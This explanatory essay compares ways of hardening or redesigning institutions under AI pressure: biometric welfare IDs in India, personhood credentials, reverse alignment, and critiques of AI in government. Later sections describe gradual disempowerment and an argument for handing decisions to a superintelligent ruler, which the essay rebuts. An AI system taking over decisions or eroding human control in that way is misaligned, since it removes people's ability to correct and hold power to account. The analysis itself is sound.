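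Leakage continued because most of the theft did not involve false identities. A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the dealer handed over. A dealer could record a sale of 25 kilograms to a genuine customer and hand over 20.

In July 2017, the state began using the readers' records to decide how much grain to send, a policy called reconciliation. Suppose a shop received 100 sacks one month and recorded sales of 80. Under the old policy, the state would have sent another 100 the next month. Under reconciliation it sent 80, since 20 should still have been in the shop. If the dealer had already sold those 20 illegally, he now had 80 sacks for customers who were entitled to 100.

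Jharkhand also held dealers accountable for grain that had gone missing in earlier months, so some shops received very little. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount that households received. Roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the reduction in grain sent out came from leakage, and the rest came from households' rations. After about four months of complaints, the state suspended the policy.

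Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5–2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms. They mainly blame how the state managed the change, which implies that a more careful state could have reduced leakage with less harm to beneficiaries.

The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues, who had surveyed villages in Jharkhand, disagree. In 2017, they found that where the fingerprint check was compulsory, 20% of households went without grain in a month, compared with 4% elsewhere. Their reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, calls the three economists' summary of their own results misleading. They argue that reconciliation was too short-lived to change their diagnosis of "pain without gain".

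The two sides agree on more than this suggests, since the randomised comparison also found that the readers alone imposed costs and brought no benefit. They disagree about how much weight to give reconciliation, where the evidence is weaker because it comes mostly from comparing months before and after the policy began.

### What Andhra Pradesh did differently

An earlier reform in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh went much better. The state used smartcards that stored recipients' fingerprints to pay wages from a public jobs programme, as well as pensions. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by the same three economists, reports a randomised rollout across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Wages arrived sooner and leakage in the jobs programme fell by about 41%, with no loss of access.

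Andhra Pradesh let people without a card keep collecting their money the old way, so a failed enrolment only denied them the convenience of the new system. Jharkhand required a fingerprint check before families could collect grain, so a clerical error in linking two records could leave a family without it.

The old route probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The smartcards also brought payment into the village and took it out of the hands of the officials who had been skimming it, whereas customers in Jharkhand faced an extra check in the same shop with the same dealer. Leaving the old route open also lets cheats keep using it, but Andhra Pradesh accepted this and still reduced leakage substantially.

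Ration shops also needed a better way to deal with errors. Jharkhand officially had fallbacks, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. But many customers had not registered a phone, and a dealer who turned them away could keep their grain. Suppose 100 customers fail the fingerprint check and 95 of them are genuine. If the shop serves all 100 and investigates later, the state loses five rations. If it turns them all away until they win an appeal, 95 families go without their rations. Muralidharan and colleagues later reviewed a decade of research on biometric checks in Indian welfare and put safeguards first among their five recommendations.

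### Surveillance and the Supreme Court

Aadhaar gives each person one number for life. If a hospital, a phone company and a tax office all store that number, anyone with access to their databases can easily use it to link a person's records. The central system also records authentication requests. Noema therefore calls centralised biometric identity "surveillance infrastructure" whose dangers depend on how democratic the state is, and adds that India's institutions have come under pressure.

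India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right. A year later, it upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but restricted its use. The government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but not for bank accounts, phone numbers or school admission. The court struck down the rule that let private companies demand it under a contract, and cut the time the agency that runs Aadhaar could keep authentication records from five years to six months. It also rejected a rule that let only the agency file criminal complaints about misuse of the data, because victims needed that right too.

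These limits came nine years after the project started, when more than a billion people had already enrolled. Parliament partly reversed the limits in 2019 by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agrees. A court can restrain whoever controls such a system, but much of the economy may already depend on the system by the time the court rules.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

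Many online services need to verify only that each account belongs to a human who doesn't already have several, not who that person is. In 2017, for example, an American consultation on internet regulation received nearly 18 million fake comments.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. It relies on AI being unable to turn up somewhere in person or break strong cryptography. The cryptography would fail if anyone, with or without AI, found a fast way to solve the mathematical problems behind it, so issuers would need a plan for replacing it.

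One way to build the system works like this:

1. A woman's phone creates a long secret number.
2. She shows the issuer a passport or visits its office. The issuer checks that it has not already given her a credential.
3. The issuer signs a disguised version of the secret, without seeing the secret itself.
4. When she joins an online forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to make a tag, and proves that the secret behind the tag has the issuer's signature.

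In short,

*tag = hash(secret, name of the service)*

A proof-of-personhood credential can give a person the same tag each time she uses a forum, so the forum can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. She gets a different tag at an online shop, and the forum, the shop and the credential's issuer can't connect the two tags, even if they pool their records. Aadhaar, by contrast, gives every service the same number. The tags don't prevent tracking by other means, such as an email address she uses at both services.

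The proof in the last step is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a red ball and a green ball might look identical to a colour-blind man, and a friend wants to prove to him that they differ without telling him which is which. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who was guessing would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. That many correct answers would convince the man that the balls differ, but he still wouldn't know which is red.

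Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. If a forum accepted five issuers, one person could open up to five accounts, but no one could open thousands alone. A single issuer would make the limit stricter, but anyone it refused would have no other way to get a credential.

### Deployments in 2026

The European Union is building the largest public system of this kind. Its digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores documents such as a driving licence and lets users prove facts from them, such as being over 18. The wallet is broader than a personhood credential and could hold one.

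EU law required every member state to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September. In December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that he expected a launch in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency also expected no security standard for the wallets by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

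The wallet is voluntary for citizens, at least in law, so they can still use the old route. Banks, phone companies and large platforms will have to accept the wallet a year after the deadline, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. In Euronews's *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups said that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track. One reason is that an ordinary digital signature looks the same every time a user shows it, so services can match signatures. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this matching.

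The best-known private system is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People look into a ball-shaped device called an Orb, which scans their irises and checks that they haven't enrolled before. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Zoom and several financial firms are adopting it. On Zoom, a verified user's phone camera checks them against the encrypted record from the Orb, and a blue badge then shows others on the call that the user is human and is who they claim to be. The badge therefore reveals more than a credential that proves only personhood. World says that it can't read the encrypted records and that outsiders can inspect its code.

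World set out to verify a billion people and had reached nearly 18 million by April 2026, according to the news site InternetUA. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) describes job cuts in June and restrictions in several countries over how the company handles biometric data. World has given people cryptocurrency for being scanned, and Brazil's data protection authority banned such payments in 2025 because they could undermine free consent.

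### Rented credentials, refusals and AI agents

A credential shows that a human enrolled, but not that a human is using the account now. Someone can verify an account and hand it to a bot, or rent the credential to a stranger. If credentials rent for $20 each and a platform allows one account per credential, 10,000 fake accounts cost $200,000. Most spammers couldn't afford that, but a government trying to sway a foreign election could. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials expire quickly or that holders regularly prove they still have them. Both measures make renting harder, but they also give honest users more chances to fail a check.

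Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity that they can use online. A credential based on government documents would shut many of them out at first. Adler and colleagues suggest that services ask for credentials only for extra features, so that people without one can still use the basic service. This would limit the harm, as Andhra Pradesh's old payment route did.

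Cryptography can stop an issuer from seeing where people use their credentials, but it can't make the issuer hand them out fairly. A hostile government could refuse them to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Audits and competing issuers would help, though services may accept only one or two well-known issuers. Holders would also need a way to appeal when a service bans them. Someone banned from a forum by mistake today can return with a new account, but a ban tied to a credential might last for years.

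Many people will also want AI agents to book tickets or sell furniture for them, and a humans-only rule on a website would block those agents. Under the proposal, an agent could carry proof that it acts for someone with a credential. If the agent cheated, the website could suspend that person without learning their name. World already offers banks a tool for verifying agents, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

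Adler and colleagues expect that even if proof of personhood is voluntary, websites will come to distrust agents without it. That would make the system work better but also put pressure on people who would rather not enrol. Aadhaar was also voluntary at first, but the government later required it for food rations.

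## Plans to redesign public institutions as a whole

Aadhaar began as a way to identify people and later changed how Indians open bank accounts and collect food. Some researchers want governments to plan such changes across many institutions at once. In July 2026, the economist Glen Weyl, the sociologist James Evans, and Chris White, who directs a laboratory at Microsoft Research, proposed this in Noema and called it *reverse alignment*.

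AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue goals compatible with human values, while reverse alignment means redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that society can use those systems safely and share the benefits. Weyl, Evans and White argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could do serious harm in a democracy, economy or legal system that isn't ready for it. Some critics think rebuilding institutions around AI would destroy them. Others fear institutions will stop serving the public even if nobody attacks or rebuilds them.

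### Reverse alignment

The essay predicts three failures if institutions stay as they are. In one, which it calls *productivity without prosperity*, companies reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so most people don't share in the gains. Redesigning institutions can be compared to electrifying factories, which gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor and much more from rearranging the factory around many small ones.

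*Execution without verification* means that AI produces text, images and code with little effort, while people still need time to check them. Organisations then automate decisions that nobody can justify. *Capacity without constraint* means that AI helps governments and large organisations monitor people and act against them, while people's means of appeal stay the same.

Suppose a tax office has enough staff for 1,000 fraud investigations a year, and 5% of them target innocent people. A tribunal that can hear 500 appeals a year can easily handle those 50 mistakes. If AI lets the office investigate 100,000 people a year with the same error rate, the office will accuse 5,000 innocent people, ten times as many as the tribunal can hear. The work needed to build each case used to protect the public by limiting the number of investigations, although no law set that limit.

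Weyl, Evans and White therefore want permanent records of how AI contributed to each government decision, AI that helps courts sort cases under human supervision, and public legal AI that lets ordinary people challenge the state at a speed and cost comparable to the state's. They also want legislatures to rebuild their expertise, some of which the US Congress lost in 1995 when it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment. These changes would restructure institutions, because people's protection would no longer depend on investigations being slow and expensive. The essay makes similar proposals in eleven other areas, including privacy, education and scientific research.

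In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) also wants to treat AI policy as institutional redesign. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgements that people accept as legitimate, and AI now produces competent-looking judgements for almost nothing. Lovén expects that the scarce resources will instead be legitimacy, verified information and a community's willingness to delegate its thinking.

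### Whether history supports redesign in advance

The Noema essay gives five historical precedents for successful redesign. Most of them followed a shock or years of visible damage:

| Precedent | What came before it |
|---|---|
| American reforms of the Progressive Era, such as antitrust enforcement and a professional civil service | Decades of powerful monopolies and corrupt party organisations |
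| The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank | The Great Depression and two world wars |
| ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and its open process for setting standards | The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 |
| India Stack | Widespread lack of bank accounts, but no single crisis |
| Taiwan's online consultations | The occupation of parliament in 2014 |

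ARPANET is the strongest example in favor of early redesign. Its funding was a response to Sputnik, but computer networks themselves had not yet harmed anyone, and the process for setting standards developed alongside the network from 1969. Early designers can still miss problems. ARPANET's designers gave email no reliable way to verify the sender, and engineers have been adding partial fixes ever since.

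A more modest way to prepare is to draft plans in advance, as British and American officials did for the Bretton Woods conference. Delegates from 44 countries reached agreement there in three weeks, largely because those officials had spent years on their drafts. A crisis may make governments act, but they act on the plans available at the time. The agreement's system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the early 1970s, but the two institutions it created, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, survived.

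The essay also treats all of these cases as successes, although it discusses the serious faults of India Stack. Estimating how often large redesigns work would require counting the failures too. The essay mentions the smart cities of the 2010s, most of which struggled because experts from different fields couldn't agree on the problem they were solving. In Toronto, for example, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs spent over two years planning a waterfront district full of sensors. It abandoned the plan in 2020 after a long dispute over privacy, citing economic uncertainty.

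RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* describes an August 2026 meeting where six of the essay's contributors discussed it with the public. One of them, Galen Hines-Pierce, argued that institutions take the shape of their era's main information technology, and that centralised statistics therefore produced centralised bodies such as the Federal Reserve. The theory is easy to fit to history in hindsight, but the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, two decades before the United States had official national income figures.

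Participants broadly agreed that cities and states were the most practical places to start. A persistent minority wanted to organise people in ways that don't rely on AI, for example by campaigning in school districts for fairer electoral boundaries. Starting with cities would at least produce evidence, since researchers could compare places that had adopted a reform with those that hadn't yet.

### Reform that keeps institutions as a source of stability

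In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had reviewed the political deepfakes of 2024, founded a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress.
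3. Institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.
4. Society needs many kinds of defence against AI's risks, and resilience is the most neglected.

They place their view on a chart that sorts people by two questions:

| | Gives little weight to human and institutional limits | Takes those limits seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential to transform society seriously** | Superintelligence will sweep the limits away | STABL: study the limits and reform institutions |
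| **Doubts or plays down that potential** | (no named position) | Protect existing institutions and make AI fit them |

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. An enthusiast might predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask which parts of a trial protect patients and whether regulators could get the same protection faster.

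If their second thesis is right, institutions have time to adapt, but reform will also be slow, and the extra time may not make up for that. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it benefits from AI, whereas a fraudster can use a new voice-cloning program the day it comes out. Institutions therefore have less time to reform where the danger comes from people who don't need an institution's cooperation.

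### The case against rebuilding around AI

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that building AI into institutions is itself the danger. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a field such as medicine or law, not a particular hospital or court. They admire institutions for their ability to change while keeping people's trust, and believe AI damages this ability in three ways.

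Some argue that AI erodes expertise whether its answers are good or bad. Correct answers leave staff with less practice and less knowledge to pass on to their successors, and somebody has to find and repair the mistakes.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) explains why employers may let this happen even if they foresee it. An organisation that cuts a trainee's job keeps all the savings, while the whole profession shares the loss of a future expert. Suppose each of 100 hospitals can save £50,000 by cutting one trainee, and each missing expert eventually costs the profession £200,000, split equally among the hospitals. A hospital that cuts a trainee bears only £2,000 of that loss. If all 100 do the same, each saves £50,000 and loses £200,000.

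Nobody knows how large this loss would be in practice. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related model in which AI leads to a collapse of shared knowledge. In the model, the collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which the paper doesn't measure. It still recommends investing in the institutions that gather and check human knowledge.

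AI also cuts decision-making short. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may never learn why, and staff have no occasion to ask whether the rule was fair. Hartzog and Silbey point to a Dutch system that falsely accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud. They also value people who refuse to follow a procedure. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report a computer's warning of an American missile attack, which turned out to be false. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that AI could dissent in this way, because it has no career to risk and its objections carry no weight.

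Finally, AI isolates people. Committees, hearings and shared offices teach people to work with those they disagree with, and people who turn to a chatbot instead get less of this practice. In one survey that Hartzog and Silbey cite, about half of workers who received shoddy AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less creative, capable and reliable.

Their argument raises a problem for anyone who separates an institution's form from its function. A court could use any procedure that reaches correct verdicts if that were its only purpose. But if a court also exists so that people can hear reasons from someone accountable for the decision, the human judge is part of its function, and replacing the judge would change that function as well as the court's form.

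Hartzog and Silbey don't expect careful design to solve this, so they prefer outright bans on the most harmful uses of AI, such as facial recognition surveillance. Other researchers have proposed using AI in government only where a person stays accountable and staff can check the system. Hartzog and Silbey reply that pressure to save time and money wears such safeguards down.

### Replies to Hartzog and Silbey

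Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the critics he is answering compare AI with ideal institutions, when real ones often work badly, according to the abstract of his reply in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell. He thinks respect for institutional roles was declining long before AI, and that AI speeds up the decline more than it causes it. He also gives an example of resistance to technology harming an institution: newspaper typesetters in New York went on strike against computers, failed to keep them out and helped to put four newspapers out of business.

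Horwitz sees the dispute as one between cost-benefit analysis and precaution against an irreversible catastrophe. Precaution requires good evidence that the harm would be irreversible. Much of Hartzog and Silbey's evidence concerns individual workers over short periods, so it supports their worry about skills better than their prediction that institutions will die. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises their paper but thinks it applies to current generative AI, not every possible kind. One supporting claim, that AI rarely produces original ideas, is already out of date.

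The argument about accountability still holds despite these replies. It is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that others may want to contest, such as taking a child into care, but a much weaker reason to keep AI away from scheduling hearings or translating forms.

### Why AI can't simply replace the civil service

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise the hope that AI will replace bureaucrats. People with this hope tend to imagine that leaders set goals and officials garble them as they pass them down, so perfectly obedient software would be an improvement.

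This idea influenced DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. One of the authors asked someone close to DOGE whether dismissing experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all mental work, would arrive in 2026.

Farrell and Shalizi argue that officials at every level spend much of their time balancing goals that nobody can measure on one scale. Suppose a housing office has one free home and two applicants, and scores them from 0 to 10:

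| | Danger in current home | Time spent waiting | Score if danger counts for 70% | Score if each counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Family B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

Family A gets the home under one weighting and Family B under the other. Software can calculate both scores instantly, but no calculation shows which weighting is right. Choosing between them is a political decision, which officials often have to make because the law is vague or its aims conflict.

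AI also can't guarantee that leaders learn what is happening below them. In Maoist China, officials exaggerated harvests, the central government took grain based on the inflated figures, and more than 30 million people starved. If a government judges its officials by AI-written summaries, the officials have a reason to write documents that the AI will summarise favourably. AI is better at finding common themes in thousands of public comments than at noticing the one comment that describes a new problem.

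Farrell and Shalizi do see good uses for AI in government. The branches of the US armed forces use such different terms that the Pentagon has a programme to standardise them, and language models translate between jargons very well. AI can also combine useful information from offices that don't know what the others hold, although this makes surveillance easier too.

Although progress could weaken some of their points, especially those about unusual cases, it won't remove the housing office's problem. A better model could predict more accurately what would happen to each family, but somebody would still have to decide how much danger matters compared with waiting.

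### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why institutions serve people in the first place. They think much of the answer is that institutions depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
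2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, for instance.
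6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens.

States have long needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even dictators need many people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that needing citizens in these ways helped make states more responsive. Governments also built schools partly because they wanted capable workers and motivated troops.

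Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike threatens that income, so ministers have to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies later supply 95% of revenue, the same strike threatens only 5%. Citizens still have the same legal rights, but less power to make the government negotiate.

People could lose economic power to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human supervision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and young people have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon replace. At first, people might get richer while their share of economic power shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

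An institution could therefore stop serving its purpose without being attacked. Election officials could protect and correctly count every ballot, and the winners might still have little reason to care what voters need. Hardening the election would not help, because no one would have attacked it. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people are losing and protect what remains, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss.

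### Do rights depend on being useful?

One objection is that people already have rights that don't depend on their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and receive a large share of public spending. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on most people's work, and that workers support pensions because they expect to retire.

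Constitutions and courts also restrain governments long after the circumstances that produced them have changed. But they rely on police officers, soldiers and clerks refusing unlawful orders. If machines carried out arrests, a government would need fewer people's cooperation to break the law. This suggests preserving the state's dependence on human cooperation, above all in its use of force.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption that AI keeps improving while people lose power. AI companies need investors, chip factories and reliable electricity, so a society in serious decline might be unable to support further progress. This could halt the process, but only after a great deal of damage. The objection applies less to relative disempowerment, in which the economy keeps growing.

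Researchers also disagree about how likely the extreme outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. Carvalho (2025) describes AGI concentrating the global economy and breaking democratic institutions as a *tail risk*, an unlikely outcome that would do enormous harm.

### The intelligence curse and the evidence from oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The name refers to the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad and unaccountable government. A ruler funded by oil has less need to educate people or win their consent to taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies income that likewise doesn't depend on most people.

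Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they offer a plan, which combines hardening with restructuring. They want to harden the world against catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and AI-assisted cyberattacks, partly because fear of these could lead governments to put AI under the control of a few people. They also want to spread economic power by developing AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and by giving ordinary people control of their own AI. They want stronger democratic institutions so that people keep their influence even if their work loses value.

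The economic part may fail if AI becomes better at a job alone than with a person's help, because workers would then gain little bargaining power from having their own AI. Shares or land would still give them an income, but only while the state respected their property. The plan therefore depends heavily on its political part.

Research on oil only partly supports the resource curse. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for growing resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen later replied that oil did obstruct democracy once governments began taking more of the revenue from foreign companies in the 1970s.

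Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Its example supports strengthening institutions before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army. No oil state has had a technology that could do nearly all of its citizens' work, so resource-rich democracies are evidence that accountable government can survive when the state depends less on its citizens, but not that it would survive if the state stopped depending on them.

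### Governments that are too weak or too controlling

Strengthening government also carries risks. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives because the state and society are both strong enough to limit each other. A state that escapes society's control becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan".

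*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples. Britain and the United States are in the corridor, China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 are despotic, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has an absent state.

Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use AGI to watch and control people far more closely, or companies and other private groups could become so capable that people stopped accepting the state's authority.

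How fast a government adopts AI affects both dangers. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that criminals and other hostile groups will outpace a government that moves too slowly, while one that moves too fast without safeguards may start using AI for surveillance. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Hammond expects slow governments to fragment or shrink to a few core tasks by default.

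A benefits office that reads every claim by hand may be unable to cope once applicants can generate claims with AI. If it lets AI search everyone's bank records instead, it could monitor a whole population. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, regulation that adapts as AI changes, and organisations that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. At the benefits office, for example, AI might sort the claims while officials decide disputed ones and a separate body controls access to bank records.

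Farrell and Shalizi are less sure that AI will strengthen dictators. People in repressive countries hide their opinions, so the state has poor data for predicting unrest. A dictator who trusts predictions based on that data may overlook the most dangerous opponents. But police can still use an inaccurate system to harass many innocent people.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading AI companies argued publicly over how much power people should give AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trained its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

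Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* gives one reason people might want to hand over more to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Fixed rules sometimes produce results that everyone regrets. If a superintelligent ruler were truly benevolent, people might ask why it should follow rules instead of always doing what is best. It could also tell people in advance whether a planned action would get them into trouble, which governments can't do for everyone.

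The argument assumes that people could tell whether the ruler was benevolent and would remain benevolent. Rules and elections protect people when they misjudge whoever is in power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who gave up their role in government would also lose much of their ability to take it back. Delegating limited decisions that people can later reverse is therefore much safer than a general transfer of power.

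Amodei's distinction is clear for cars and parliaments, but much of government is harder to classify. An AI that decides one family's housing application is completing a task. If the same AI decides every application in a country, the weight it gives to danger and waiting time becomes the country's housing policy, even if no elected official chose it.

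## When protection works and when it fails: the cases compared

A housing office that lets AI rank its applicants can first test the software on last year's cases, and can go back to human ranking if the results are bad. A government that runs every department on the same software may be unable to do either. The choice between hardening an institution and restructuring it therefore depends on whether the replacement can be tested and reversed, as well as on how badly the existing institution is failing.

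An institution can keep hardening its current form as long as this still protects the function it serves, defence gets easier about as fast as attack, and the protection doesn't lead people to rely more on something that may fail. Before it restructures, it needs to know whether anyone has tested the replacement, whether it could undo the change, and who would gain power from the change.

| Case | Does protecting the form still protect the function? | Does defence get cheaper as fast as attack? | Does protection increase reliance on what may fail? | Is a tested replacement available? | Is the change reversible? | Who gains power from it? |
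|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River levees | Up to the flood they are built for | No attacker, but higher walls cost more | Yes | Partly: the Dutch made room for rivers, but relocation has mostly failed | Rarely | Whoever controls land use |
| Thames Estuary | For some decades | No attacker, but the sea keeps rising | Probably | Only other engineering works | Until construction starts | The Environment Agency |
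| Counting votes | Not on paperless machines | Probably not for software; paper hardly needs it | Little sign of it | Yes: paper ballots and audits | Yes | Local officials and rival observers |
| Voters' judgement | No, because filters can't block lawful persuasion | Little for a defence to block | Unknown | Partly: citizens' assemblies, which are small | Yes | Whoever sets the assembly's question |
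| Recordings as evidence | Less and less | No for detectors; signing is already cheap | Possibly, if unlabelled fakes look genuine | Yes: people who vouch for them | Yes | Publishers and certificate issuers |
| Banks' voice and face checks | Less and less | Probably not | Plausible but unmeasured | Yes: keys on customers' devices | Yes | Banks and phone makers |
| Banks' networks | For now, at well-run banks | Perhaps, since AI also finds flaws for defenders | Plausible but unmeasured | Partly: disconnected backups | Yes | Little change |
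| Bank deposits | Not if customers can withdraw within hours | No attacker | Yes, where regulation is weak | Partly: loans against collateral placed in advance | Yes | Central banks |
| Essays and cover letters | No | No, since disguise tools beat detectors | Unknown | Yes: supervised exams and paid trials | Yes | Examiners and employers |
| Identity documents | Less and less | Probably not | Unknown | Partly: Aadhaar, which shut some people out | Hardly, once services depend on it | Whoever issues the identity |
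| Government as a whole | Not if it stops needing people | Often no attacker | Possibly, as staff lose skills | No | Unclear | Governments and AI companies |

Many of these entries are judgements. The evidence on reliance is strongest for levees and deposit insurance, and nobody has studied it in most of the AI cases.

### Where the cases disagree

Levees drew people into areas that could still flood, but British payment firms seem to have become more careful once they had to refund fraud victims. The most likely reason is that the firms pay when their own checks fail, whereas developers who build behind a levee have usually sold the houses long before a flood. Hardening is therefore safer when the people who decide how far to rely on a protection also bear the losses when it fails.

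The cases also differ in how hard it is to find a replacement. Many of the tested replacements are older than the procedures they replace. Paper ballots came before touchscreens, sworn witnesses before video, and exam halls before take-home essays. Their faults are well known, and people still remember how to run them. Personhood credentials and nationwide online deliberation have no such record. An institution can restructure quickly if it has a usable older form to return to, but will probably make mistakes if it has to invent a new one.

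A technology that has worked in one place can still fail in another. Fingerprint checks worked well in Andhra Pradesh but badly in Jharkhand, where they did not address most of the theft and families had no dependable alternative. Paper ballots avoided both problems because they removed the reliance on software that people were worried about, and nearly every voter could use them.

Power matters most where a change is hard to undo. A university that gives its examiners too much influence can change the rules next year, but a country that has tied food, tax and banking to one identity number will find it much harder to correct a mistake.

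Some of the cases involve no attacker. An election can lose its value because campaigns gain a new, lawful way to persuade people, and a tax tribunal can be overwhelmed because investigations have become cheap. Political scientists were studying failures of this kind well before AI.

### Rules that stay the same while their effect changes

The American rule of evidence on voice recordings hasn't changed, but it now lets in good clones as well as genuine recordings. This is an example of *institutional drift*, in which a rule stays the same while a change in its surroundings alters its effect.

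Hacker (2004) used the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* to explain why Americans were losing protection against illness and unemployment even though most social programmes had survived. One of his examples is a 1974 law on workplace benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid for them directly, and companies rushed to set up such plans. When states later tried to extend health coverage, the exemption stood in their way. To keep it, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law.

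Drift is one of four ways in which Hacker thinks a policy can change. Which is likeliest depends on how easily people can reinterpret the existing rules and how easily legislators can pass new ones:

| | Rules are hard to reinterpret | Rules are easy to reinterpret |
|---|---|---|
| **New laws are hard to pass** | Drift: the rules stay, but their effect changes | Conversion: people turn the old rules to a new purpose |
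| **New laws are easier to pass** | Layering: legislators add new rules on top of the old ones | Revision: legislators amend or replace the rules |

On this account, a bank is in little danger of drift, because its managers can rewrite its procedures. Courts and elections are in more danger, since their rules are detailed and changing them takes wide agreement.

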